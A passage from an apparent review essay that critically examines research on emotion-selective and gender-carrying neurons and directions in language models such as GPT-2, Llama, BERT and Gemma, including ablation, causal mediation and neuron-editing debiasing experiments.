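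A follow-up on the same 8B model deepens the doubts. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, also chose the lowest-entropy 1%, using different dialogues. Setting those neurons to zero *raised* accuracy for five of the six emotions. They then developed an "adaptive" method, which picks neurons by how much their average activation differs between target and non-target sentences and weakens them instead of silencing them:

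| Emotion | Change in accuracy, neurons set to zero | Change in accuracy, adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46% | −9.25% |
| Sadness | +4.32% | −8.63% |
| Anger | +7.92% | −10.14% |
| Fear | +1.22% | −7.85% |
| Surprise | −2.85% | −11.42% |
| Disgust | +3.47% | −14.26% |

The right-hand column is much weaker evidence than it looks. The adaptive method strengthens the intervention when accuracy on the development data doesn't fall, so it largely guarantees the result it is supposed to test. The drops carry over to new test sets, but that might happen with almost any group of neurons suppressed until performance fell. Zheng and colleagues don't report running the procedure on random neurons.

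The two studies also differ on where the neurons are. Lee and colleagues found them mostly in the middle layers of the 8B model, while Zheng and colleagues found them near the top, with few before layer 25. The difference may come from the data or from the formula. The entropy formula printed by Zheng and colleagues omits the step that makes the six shares add up to 1. If their code also omits it, a neuron that fires on 0.01% of tokens for every emotion gets a better score than the disgust-selective neuron in the example above, and so does a neuron that fires on every token.

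The evidence is clearer for speech. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) compared four ways of selecting emotion-sensitive neurons in three models that take audio as input. Deactivating the neurons selected for an emotion reduced recognition of that emotion most and left recognition of the others mostly intact. This is the pattern one would want to see in text, but spoken emotion also shows in tone of voice, so the result may not carry over.

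Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, examined whether emotion neurons work across languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model that reads whole sentences at once, to classify emotions in English. They then studied the 768 units of its second-to-last layer on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian text. They treated the units whose activation varied most between emotions as emotion-sensitive. About 15% of these were "polyglot", meaning their standardised activation was above 0.5 for the same emotion in all four languages, and 35% were active in only one language.

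These units are coordinates of a hidden state, like the ones Bolukbasi and colleagues studied in BERT, not feed-forward neurons. The cut-off is also sharp, so a unit at 0.51 in Arabic and 0.49 in the other three languages would count as purely Arabic. The model was poor at the task, with F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.44. Singh and colleagues did no ablation, used no random control, and left causal tests to future work.

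### Replicating a geometry

Findings about directions call for a different kind of replication than findings about single neurons. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes them as tracking the emotional tone of a conversation and influencing the model's output. In September of that year, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the descriptive part of the Anthropic study on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google without chat training.

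Hollowell kept every setting the original study disclosed and changed only the model studied. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories, 12 for each pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, and averaged Gemma's residual stream over each story from the 50th token on. To get each emotion's vector, he subtracted the average for all emotions from that emotion's average, then removed components that also vary in neutral dialogues.

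A comparison of individual coordinates between Claude and Gemma would be meaningless. Hollowell compared how the emotions are arranged relative to one another, which stays the same if someone rotates a model's whole space. He also stated beforehand what would count as a qualitative failure, though without numerical thresholds:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation on the main axis | about 27% | 26.7% |
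| Variation on the next axis | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Main axis and human ratings of pleasantness (correlation) | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Next axis and human ratings of arousal (correlation) | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The human ratings cover only 45 of the emotions, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.72 could easily be chance. The result for arousal, meaning how agitated or calm an emotion is, matches the original almost exactly. Hollowell still doesn't count it as replicated, because the match appears only in late layers and the second axis stops tracking arousal when he computes the axes from the 45 rated emotions alone.

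Families of emotions such as joy, anger and fear also reappeared, though with blurred boundaries. Hollowell measured agreement between groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Gemma's groupings agreed with Claude's at 0.66 on average. This was almost as high as the 0.69 agreement among Gemma's own groupings when he restarted the clustering algorithm from different random points.

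Part of the agreement may come from language itself. Gemma's token embeddings, which carry no context, already correlate at 0.48 with the pleasantness ratings. Two models trained on similar text could share much of this geometry simply because both learned which words appear in similar contexts. Claude also wrote the stories for both studies, so the result is about how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it.

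The replication leaves out the steering experiments, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses these directions. It also can't show whether the two models have any neurons in common, because their directions could be arranged the same way without any neurons matching. Directions are no easier than neurons to label from their strongest activations. At least 52% of Gemma's emotion vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own, and even in documents containing the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

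## Neurons that carry gender in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for neurons that change a model's choice between "he" and "she" after a mention of someone's occupation, whereas the studies of emotion neurons mostly chose neurons by how they respond to text. The method comes from statistics, where researchers use it to find out how a treatment works. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then has an indirect effect through the aspirin, called the mediator, and a direct effect by every other route. In Vig and colleagues' study, the treatment is a one-word change to the prompt, the mediator is a neuron, and the outcome is the model's preference between the pronouns.

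### Changing the word, then changing only the neuron

In their worked example, GPT-2 reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The outcome $y$ is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

$$y(\text{nurse}) = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so the ratio is about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

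$$\text{total effect} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

For an occupation with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", they put in "woman" and turn the ratio round.

To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they run "The man said that" and record the neuron's value at "man". They then run "The nurse said that", put the recorded value in place of the neuron's own value at "nurse", and let the rest of the network compute as usual. If $z$ is the neuron's value,

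$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{direct effect} = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

If the swap moves the ratio from 0.140 to 0.147, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.05. The direct effect comes from the opposite experiment, in which the text contains "man" but the neuron keeps its value from "nurse". If the direct effect is almost as large as the total effect, the model can do without this neuron. The direct effect therefore comes closer to testing whether the neuron is necessary. Vig and colleagues' neuron results are indirect effects, which test the neuron's effect on output.

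They averaged these effects over 2,873 sentences, made by putting 169 occupations into 17 templates such as "The [occupation] said that" and "The [occupation] ate because". They changed neurons only at the occupation word.

Their neurons are the coordinates of the vector at the occupation word, taken at the embedding and after each layer, rather than the feed-forward neurons that "neuron" usually means in a transformer. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special role. GPT-2 small has 768 of them at each of 13 stages, or 9,984 in all. Because each layer adds to a running sum, the same coordinate often has a similar effect in neighbouring layers, so some of the 9,984 neurons are close to being one number counted several times.

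### Where the effects lie

In GPT-2, the neurons with the strongest effects on gender are in the word embedding and the first layer after it. The effects then drop quickly, with a small rise in the middle layers. When Vig and colleagues swapped neurons in groups, starting with the strongest, swapping about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of swapping them all. Of those, 57% came from the embedding and the first layer, which hold only 15% of the neurons. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect.

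Vig and colleagues call gender bias "sparse" because relatively few components account for much of the effect. But 4% of 9,984 neurons is about 400, and these results don't identify any single one as a gender neuron.

The design also explains part of the pattern. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so the 768 embedding coordinates, which are 7.7% of the neurons, must produce the full total effect in any model. This makes the finding that 4% is enough less striking. At the end of the network, the vector at "nurse" no longer feeds into the prediction after "that", so changing it there has no effect. Some decline from the first layers to the last was therefore inevitable. The rise in the middle layers is more informative, because the design does not force it and it was absent from a model with random weights.

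Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis with three other measures, such as the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. The broad pattern held, although the effects looked less sparse in absolute terms.

### Model size and other model families

Total effects vary a good deal between versions of GPT-2, and the neurons' separate indirect effects add up to only a small part of them:

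| Model | Total effect | Sum of separate indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 225.2 | 2.9 |

GPT-2 small with random weights has a total effect of only 0.12, so the effect comes from training. The effect doesn't grow steadily with model size, although it is by far the largest in GPT-2 XL. Vig and colleagues found a fairly steady increase with size, however, on two other datasets, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

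They conclude from the gap between the columns that neurons work "synergistically", each amplifying the others. But much of the gap may arise because the outcome is a ratio, and separate influences on a ratio multiply. Suppose 100 neurons each raise it by 4%, regardless of what the others do. Their separate effects add up to 4.0, the same as in GPT-2 small, but together they multiply the ratio by about 50. Neurons that each shift the logits by a fixed amount, without interacting, could therefore produce most of the gap. Adding up shifts in the logarithm of the ratio would have been a fairer test.

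Another published comparison probably has its male and female labels swapped. Vig and colleagues report larger effects for stereotypically female occupations than for male ones, for example 120.60 against 94.75 in GPT-2 medium, and suggest that women's occupations carry stronger stereotypes. The overall average is 115.95, so the group with the larger effect must make up 82% of the occupations. But once words like "actress" and "waiter" are left out, the list has 122 stereotypically male occupations and 26 female ones, so male occupations make up 82%. The figures for the distilled, large and XL models imply almost the same share.

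GPT-2's neuron pattern holds only loosely in other model families. Vig and colleagues tested two more models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, and three that fill in masked words, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. None showed GPT-2's sharp drop after the embedding. In most, the effects declined gradually towards zero, while in Transformer-XL they rose through the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the differences. The total effects were also much smaller than in GPT-2, ranging from 0.7 in the base version of XLNet to 36 in Transformer-XL. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had smaller effects on the occupation sentences than the base versions.

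They also tried a neutral version of the test, with "person" as the replacement word and "they" as the pronoun. In GPT-2 medium, the neurons' effects were lower and spread much more evenly over the layers. They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. But the test can't separate the singular "they" from the plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" may well be the accountant's clients.

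### What a shift between "he" and "she" establishes

These experiments are good evidence that the selected neurons together affect the choice between "he" and "she", but much weaker evidence that any of them detects gender. "Nurse" and "man" differ in many ways besides gender. For example, only "nurse" names a medical job. A neuron that responds to medical words would take different values in the two sentences, and if it also made the model more likely to predict "she", it would have an indirect effect. The outcome measures only the probabilities of the two pronouns, so a swap that changed the probability of "hospital" far more than that of "she" would still look like a gender effect.

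The total effect also mixes factual and stereotypical gender. Suppose a model had no stereotype about nurses and gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that", but still favoured "he" for a man. Its ratio would go from 1 to 13.1, a total effect of 12.1. A large effect can thus come partly from the meaning of "man", and the neurons behind it may carry that meaning as much as assumptions about nurses. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) criticises earlier work for often failing to separate factual from stereotypical gender, a distinction that matters a great deal when trying to reduce bias by switching neurons off.

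The templates limit the result further. With "man" as the subject, "he" was 3 times as likely as "she" in one template and 55 times as likely in another. All the sentences are short, with the occupation as the second word and the pronoun soon after it, so they may be poor evidence of how GPT-2 keeps track of a character's gender over a page.

### Later tests on GPT-2

In the closest replication, *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) ran the neuron test on GPT-2 small with four templates and 169 occupations. The strongest 2.5% of neurons were again mostly in the first two layers, counting the embedding as a layer. This confirms the calculation but is little evidence that the pattern is general, because they used the same model and design.

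Their totals are harder to accept. They report an average total effect of 2.865, against 112.3 in the original study. Different templates could account for some of this, but they also report 3.964 for male occupations and 30.227 for female ones, and an overall average shouldn't be lower than both. After they fine-tuned the model to detect toxic comments, the total effect fell to 0.122, which they interpret as reduced bias. The randomly initialised model in Vig and colleagues' study had almost exactly the same value. A model that predicts nearly the same pronouns after "man" and "nurse" has probably lost much of its ability to predict pronouns, which would lower the score even if the stereotypes remained.

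Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, also studied GPT-2 small with Vig and colleagues' templates, but they tested attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that carry information from one position to another. They made the swaps at the last word of the prompt. Three search methods each identified about ten heads. All three methods identified five of the same heads, and most of the heads were in the final layers. Vig and colleagues had found the most influential heads in the middle layers, using sentences with two people and an ambiguous pronoun. Chintam and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the data.

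The late attention heads fit well with the early neurons, because gender information enters at the occupation word and something has to carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the pronoun. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) supports this account with 1,000 sentences in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a larger open model. Feed-forward layers near the bottom mattered most at the occupation word, and attention layers near the top mattered most at the final word, although late feed-forward layers also contributed somewhat in GPT-2 XL.

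Chintam and colleagues then tested whether the heads they had selected matter outside the templates by fine-tuning only those heads on text with balanced pronouns. On a separate set of sentence pairs, the best of these models preferred the stereotyped sentence 55% of the time, down from 58%, while fine-tuning random heads made no difference. On another benchmark, fine-tuning the selected heads hardly helped. Heads that produce a stereotype in one kind of sentence may contribute little to it in another.

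Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used 986 of the occupation sentences to search GPT-2 small for a circuit that reproduces the model's preference. At most 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections between components were enough to recover over 80% of the difference between the logits of "he" and "she". This is consistent with Vig and colleagues' finding that a small part of the network can account for the behaviour, and it doesn't depend on their ratio or on single coordinates. But it doesn't identify one small part as the mechanism, since Hanna and colleagues note that many different circuits can reach the same score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, also warn that the parts such methods find depend on the contrast sentence and the template.

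### A handful of units in an LSTM

If neurons combine, testing them one at a time and ranking the results may miss the best small group. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, search for the group directly. They used Vig and colleagues' sentences but a different kind of model, an LSTM trained on Wikipedia with two layers of 650 units. Their method learns which units to change and what values to give them. If $h$ is the vector of units at the occupation word, the changed vector is

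$$\hat{h} = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

where $m$ has a 1 for each unit to be changed and a 0 for the rest, and $b$ holds the new values. Training looks for the $m$ and $b$ that most favour the pronoun the model would otherwise have ranked lower, with a limit on the number of units.

On average, changing 5.7 of the 1,300 units at the occupation word reversed the model's preference in 95.8% of cases. When De Cao and colleagues applied the change at every word, 3.3 units reversed it every time. They ran the search for the occupation word ten times and list the units that it chose. Those it chose in at least half the runs were:

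| Unit | Value for "he" | Value for "she" | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 100% |
| 563 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 288 | −1.00 | −0.89 | 100% |
| 474 | 1.00 | −0.72 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 50% |

Units 456 and 563 look like the best candidates for gender neurons, since their values flip with the pronoun. The search selected unit 288 every time but gave it almost the same value for both pronouns, so it can hardly determine which pronoun the model uses. It may instead make the model more responsive to the other units. A unit's selection therefore doesn't prove that it represents gender. Only unit 456 also appears in the list for changes at every word, so the choice of units depends heavily on how one intervenes.

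Like Vig and colleagues, De Cao and colleagues found that a small fraction of units can control the pronoun, but the two fractions aren't comparable. Vig and colleagues used values the neurons take in another sentence and tried to match the full effect. De Cao and colleagues chose whatever values worked best and needed only to change which pronoun the model favored. Many of the values they found are 1 or −1, the same extremes at which OpenAI held the sentiment neuron, so it's unclear how much the model relies on these units in normal use.

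De Cao and colleagues also conclude that the units have no other discernible role. They penalized changes to the model's other predictions, and intervening at the occupation word changed those predictions very little. But they measured this on the same template sentences, so they would have missed a unit that also tracked, for example, whether a sentence is a question.

### Guessing gender from an invented name

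All these experiments use occupations. *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses invented names, which carry no stereotype except through their form. English speakers tend to hear names that end in a vowel as female. Duan and colleagues had people and GPT-2 XL complete openings such as "Although Pelcra was sick" and "Although Pelcrad was sick". People treated the person as female 54% of the time when the name ended in a vowel and 7% when it ended in a consonant. GPT-2 XL receives only text, so any effect of "sound" in the model is an effect of spelling.

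They used half the items to choose neurons and the other half to test them. Each neuron's score is its activation $a$ multiplied by the rate at which the model's preference changes with it, added up over the items:

$$\sum_i a^{(i)}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial a^{(i)}} \log \frac{p(\text{expected pronoun})}{p(\text{other pronoun})}$$

They call this a "direct effect", in a different sense from Vig and colleagues: it estimates how much the neuron itself pushes the output. A neuron that always favoured "he" would score positively on half the names and negatively on the rest, so the sum favours neurons whose influence varies with the name. The researchers then switched off or doubled the top 5 and the top 50, and did the same with random neurons. The figures are average logit differences in favour of the expected pronoun:

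| Neurons changed | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Top 5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Top 50 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 50 random | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A difference of 0.51 means the odds of the expected pronoun are about 1.7 to 1. Without the top 50 neurons the odds are almost even, and with those neurons doubled they are about 3 to 1. The test names weren't used to select the neurons, so the result can't come from fitting the neurons to particular names. If Duan and colleagues mean feed-forward neurons, as their method implies, 50 is about one in 6,000 of those in GPT-2 XL.

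The main weakness is that the unaltered model showed hardly any effect to remove. Its preference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053) with only 16 test items, and it varied widely between them, averaging 0.51 with a standard error of about 0.3. The drop from 0.51 to 0.34 could easily be noise. Duan and colleagues also compare each condition with zero, when they should compare it with the unaltered model.

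Random neurons are also a weak control, since most neurons in a large model have almost no influence on the choice between "he" and "she". A stricter control would use neurons that strongly affect the two pronouns in other sentences but scored low on the invented names. If switching those off did just as much damage, the selected neurons would be general pronoun neurons, not specifically linked to how a name ends. Duan and colleagues didn't test the selected neurons on real names or occupations, so it is unknown whether the 50 neurons that influence the pronoun for "Pelcra" also help GPT-2 XL choose one for a nurse.

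## Gender neurons in Llama and what is lost when they are switched off

The GPT-2 experiments mostly ranked many neurons at once. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) instead name individual "gender neurons" in Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They hoped to reduce gender bias by switching off such neurons. Whether that works depends on what else the neurons do, especially whether the model also relies on them to identify a sister as female.

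### Four neurons from two sentences

Yu and Ananiadou score a neuron by how much its output raises the log-probability of the predicted word $w$. If $x$ is the residual-stream vector that enters the feed-forward layer, $m$ the neuron's activation and $v$ its output vector, then

$$\text{importance} = \log p(w \mid x + m v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

They get both probabilities with the logit lens. A neuron that raises the probability of "woman" from 1.0% to 1.2% scores 0.18. Because the lens leaves out later layers, the score favours neurons near the end of the network. For earlier neurons they use a second score, which measures how closely the neuron's output vector lines up with the input vectors of important attention neurons. (An attention neuron is one of the values that an attention head carries from one position to another.)

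They applied these scores to just two prompts. After "The nurse is a", Llama-7B ranks "woman" 15th among all possible next tokens and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", it ranks "man" 4th and "woman" 189th. From the neurons that scored highly on both prompts, they picked out four whose output vectors favour gendered words:

| Neuron | Words it promotes | Activation, "The nurse is a" | Activation, "The guard is a" |
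|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, neuron 17 | herself, woman, actress | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Layer 14, neuron 6938 | himself, male, his | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Layer 18, head 7, attention neuron 56 | himself, gentleman, male | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| Layer 20, neuron 3114 | herself, mother, woman | 1.09 | −0.03 |

If each unit of neuron 3114's activation added 1 to the logit of "woman" relative to "man", the neuron would roughly triple the odds of "woman" after "The nurse is a" and lower them by 3% after "The guard is a". The second activation, −0.03, is close to zero, although Yu and Ananiadou emphasise that the two have opposite signs. Neuron 3114 seems to promote female words and otherwise be inactive. Attention neuron 56 is a better candidate for a neuron that promotes both female and male words, since its two values are almost equal in size.

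Two sentences are very little evidence that neuron 3114 is selective. "Nurse" and "guard" differ in more than gender, as do "nurse" and "man" in the GPT-2 experiments, and Yu and Ananiadou don't report how often the neuron fires on ordinary text. The words it promotes also include "daughter", "sister" and "mom", so it may well fire after "My aunt is a" for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

They did look for shared neurons in 1,000 further sentences. The ten neurons with the highest average scores ranked among the top 300 in more than 60% of the sentences, which is far above chance given that the model has 483,328 neurons by their count. But they used the same 1,000 sentences to choose those ten, and they don't say whether any of the four named neurons is among them.

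The sentences come from their dataset CommonWords, which pairs 500 everyday words with each gender, as in "The nurse is a man" and "The nurse is a woman". Yu and Ananiadou count how often the male sentence is more predictable to a model, and treat any departure from 50% as bias. For words describing character traits, five models scored between 88.5% and 97.5%. This is an odd measure of stereotyping, because if half the traits had a male stereotype and half a female one, a model that followed every stereotype would score exactly 50%. At 97.5%, the male sentence is more predictable for nearly every trait, presumably including "nurturing", so the measure mostly reflects a general preference for male words.

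### Two neurons the whole model depends on

Neurons 7003 and 4090 in layer 2 were both among the ten highest-scoring neurons, but neither seems specifically related to gender. Both respond to the marker that opens every text, which comes before any mention of nurses or guards.

When Yu and Ananiadou set both neurons to zero, accuracy on a reading comprehension test fell from 63.5% to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 51.9% to 7.5%. Given "3+5=", the model answered "1" instead of "8", and the activation of a layer-19 neuron that promotes "eight" fell from 3.79 to 0.48.

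Much of this collapse probably comes from losing a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero leaves the model unable to generate text, while removing the other 7,000 largest outliers lowers performance by at most a few percentage points. Apple's *the super weight* places this weight in layer 2, in the output vector of neuron 7003. If both teams number the layers the same way, switching off neuron 7003 also removes the super weight. The neuron numbers are unlikely to match by chance, since the layer has 11,008 neurons.

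Every prediction, including that of "woman", depends on a neuron like this, so it scores highly in a search for gender neurons. Yu and Ananiadou point out that averaging over more gendered sentences doesn't remove it from the results. The problem may be less common in other models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that removing the largest weights had no effect in two models, although it confirms that the OLMo models have critical super weights.

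### Editing 50 neurons in five models

To avoid these general neurons, Yu and Ananiadou's editing method discards candidates that matter mainly at the opening marker. It then switches off the remaining candidates one at a time, measures the effect on CommonWords and arithmetic, and selects 50 neurons to set to zero.

They test the result on two bias benchmarks. WinoGender compares how predictable the model finds paired sentences that differ in gender. StereoSet offers three versions of a sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same with "determined", and the same with "fish". If LMS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible version to the nonsensical one, and SS the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, the combined score is

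$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

A perfect model would score 100, with LMS at 100 and SS at 50.

| Model | WinoGender difference (lower is better) | StereoSet ICAT (higher is better) | Reading accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.95 → 0.81 | 58.5 → 61.6 | 63.5% → 63.5% | 51.9% → 52.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 1.02 → 0.84 | 58.9 → 58.9 | 63.5% → 63.0% | 55.0% → 55.1% |
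| Vicuna-7B | 1.16 → 1.05 | 60.1 → 61.0 | 66.0% → 66.5% | 2.4% → 2.8% |
| Llava-7B | 1.17 → 1.10 | 60.0 → 60.3 | 67.0% → 67.0% | 26.4% → 27.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.98 → 0.79 | 59.9 → 61.4 | 65.5% → 65.5% | 84.3% → 83.4% |

The method does little damage to the models' other abilities, but it removes little bias. The WinoGender difference shrinks by 6% to 19%. The largest gain on StereoSet is 3.1 points, in Llama-7B. If that model prefers a sensible sentence about 90% of the time, the gain amounts to about 18 of the 1,026 examples. Fine-tuning Llama-7B on sentences with the stereotypes reversed reduces bias more on both benchmarks but lowers reading accuracy to 55.5%.

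A comparison method that uses the same importance scores without the filters raised Llama-7B's StereoSet score to 70.4, more than any other method. But reading accuracy fell to 28.5% and arithmetic to 2.0%, so a better bias score can result from damage to the model's general abilities.

Yu and Ananiadou guard against this with four tests of general ability, but none covers factual gender. A model could assign a much lower probability to a sister being a woman and still do well on physics questions and arithmetic.

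### Integrated gradients and bias neurons in BERT

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried a similar repair on the masked-word models BERT and RoBERTa in *The Devil is in the Neurons*. Their gender prompts attached a judgement to a person and masked the gender, as in "The gender of this lonely person is" followed by a mask. The team then compared the probabilities the models gave to "female" and "male".

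To find the neurons responsible, they adapted a method called integrated gradients. An ordinary gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a neuron's activation, so it can miss a neuron that has already had its full effect. Suppose the gap between the two probabilities grows from 0.2 to 0.5 as a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.5. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, even though the neuron has added 0.3 to the gap.

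Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along the whole path from zero to the neuron's actual value $w$. If $G$ is the gap and $G'$ its gradient,

$$\text{score} = w \int_0^1 G'(\alpha w)\, d\alpha = G(w) - G(0), \qquad G = |p(\text{female}) - p(\text{male})|$$

Liu and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps. The second equality is ordinary calculus and holds when only one neuron changes. The score then equals the amount by which the gap would shrink if someone set that neuron to zero. (If a program scales many neurons together to save time, their scores add up to the group's total effect, and the equality no longer holds for each neuron.)

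In one test with negative adjectives, switching off every neuron that scores at least 20% as high as the top one shrank the gender gap by 23%, and doubling the same neurons' activations widened it by 29%. Randomly chosen neurons had very little effect. The reduction is close to guaranteed, because the score already measures what happens when a neuron's activation is set to zero. The increase is better evidence because the score doesn't guarantee it.

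For gender in BERT, the rule selected an average of 1.09 neurons per case. It selects a single neuron only when the runner-up scores less than a fifth as high as the leader, so the effect seems highly concentrated. But these neurons may be too specific to count as gender neurons. Liu and colleagues report that the selected neurons stay mostly the same when the wording of the prompt changes, but that different groups and kinds of adjective share almost none. Their figures for this cover ethnicity, appearance and politics. If the same is true of gender, the neuron behind the prediction for "lonely" usually differs from the one behind "clever".

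The relative cut-off also makes the number of bias neurons a poor measure of bias. FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa retrained on balanced text, has 10.06 bias neurons on average, against 10.35 for RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues conclude that retraining moved the neurons to earlier layers instead of removing them. But the rule always selects the top-scoring neuron and any others within a fifth of its score, so it would find bias neurons even if every score had fallen by 90%.

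On StereoSet, Liu and colleagues got larger improvements than Yu and Ananiadou did:

| Model and neurons switched off | Prefers the stereotype (50% is ideal) | Prefers a sensible sentence | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 56.93% | 87.29% | 75.19 |
| BERT, neurons behind the gap | 52.78% | 86.64% | 81.82 |
| BERT, neurons behind either word | 51.01% | 31.47% | 30.83 |
| RoBERTa, none | 62.46% | 91.70% | 68.85 |
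| RoBERTa, neurons behind the gap | 57.43% | 91.39% | 77.81 |
| RoBERTa, neurons behind either word | 53.82% | 30.61% | 28.27 |

The rows for "either word" use plain integrated gradients, which scores a neuron by its effect on the probability of one word, such as "female", and ignores the other. This selects any neuron the model needs to produce that word. With those neurons off, BERT gave nonsense like "more fish than boys" a higher probability than sensible text in more than two-thirds of cases. Its stereotype score is close to the ideal of 50%, which a model choosing at random would also get.

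Using the gap avoids this kind of damage, but it doesn't protect factual gender, because a neuron that separates "female" from "male" after "lonely" might do the same after "pregnant". StereoSet's nonsense sentences wouldn't reveal the loss of such a neuron.

### A benchmark for facts as well as stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze built the GKnow benchmark to measure both. One stereotyped prompt is "The nurse is nice, isn't", and one factual prompt is "The sister is nice, isn't". They also count prompts with names such as "Mary" as factual. The full set has 91,490 prompts, of which they used 6,992.

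They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B by plain integrated gradients on stereotyped prompts such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:". They set the top 10 or top 50 to zero and tested the models on separate prompts of both kinds. For each prompt they compared the expected word, the word for the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). The three figures add up to 100, so they are shares of the probability that these words receive between them. With 50 neurons off, the shares changed as follows:

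| Model and prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotyped | 67.66 → 47.03 | 28.90 → 23.81 | 3.43 → 29.16 |
| Llama, factual | 91.49 → 79.86 | 7.17 → 12.38 | 1.33 → 7.77 |
| Olmo, stereotyped | 63.66 → 56.26 | 26.62 → 31.11 | 9.72 → 12.63 |
| Olmo, factual | 90.07 → 82.80 | 7.95 → 13.49 | 1.98 → 3.71 |

Llama preferred the stereotyped word on 78.75% of the stereotyped prompts before its gender neurons were switched off and on 52.50% afterward, close to the 50% that StereoSet treats as ideal. On 104 gender examples from StereoSet itself, the figure fell from 65.38% to 60.58%, and the model rarely switched to the nonsensical word. A researcher who ran only these stereotype tests would probably report a fairer model with little damage.

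Llama originally preferred the right word on all the factual prompts, but with 50 neurons switched off it did so on 89.56%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 182 factual prompts, in which case the altered model preferred the wrong gender on 10 and the neutral word on 9.

In a starker example, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, switched off 11 neurons in GPT-2 large that affect male words much more than female ones. On 561 sentence pairs about Indian stereotypes, the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence fell from 61.3% to 50.3%, where 50% would mean no preference. They also gave the model short biographies and checked whether it then assigned more probability to male or to female words. For men's biographies, it favoured male words 98.37% of the time before the change and 5.00% after it. For women's biographies, it favoured female words 99.21% of the time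 after the change, so it now favoured female words for almost all the biographies.

Switching off a single "female" neuron had the reverse effect, cutting the correct share for women's biographies from 95.08% to 13.93%. That is an unusually large effect for one neuron, but the model may not have lost the information. If removing the neuron pushed the output toward male words by the same amount on every text, the model could get nearly all the women's biographies wrong while still favouring female words more for women than for men. Kavuri and colleagues don't test for this, and they take both results as evidence that they found the right neurons.

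### Whether the stereotype fell further than the fact

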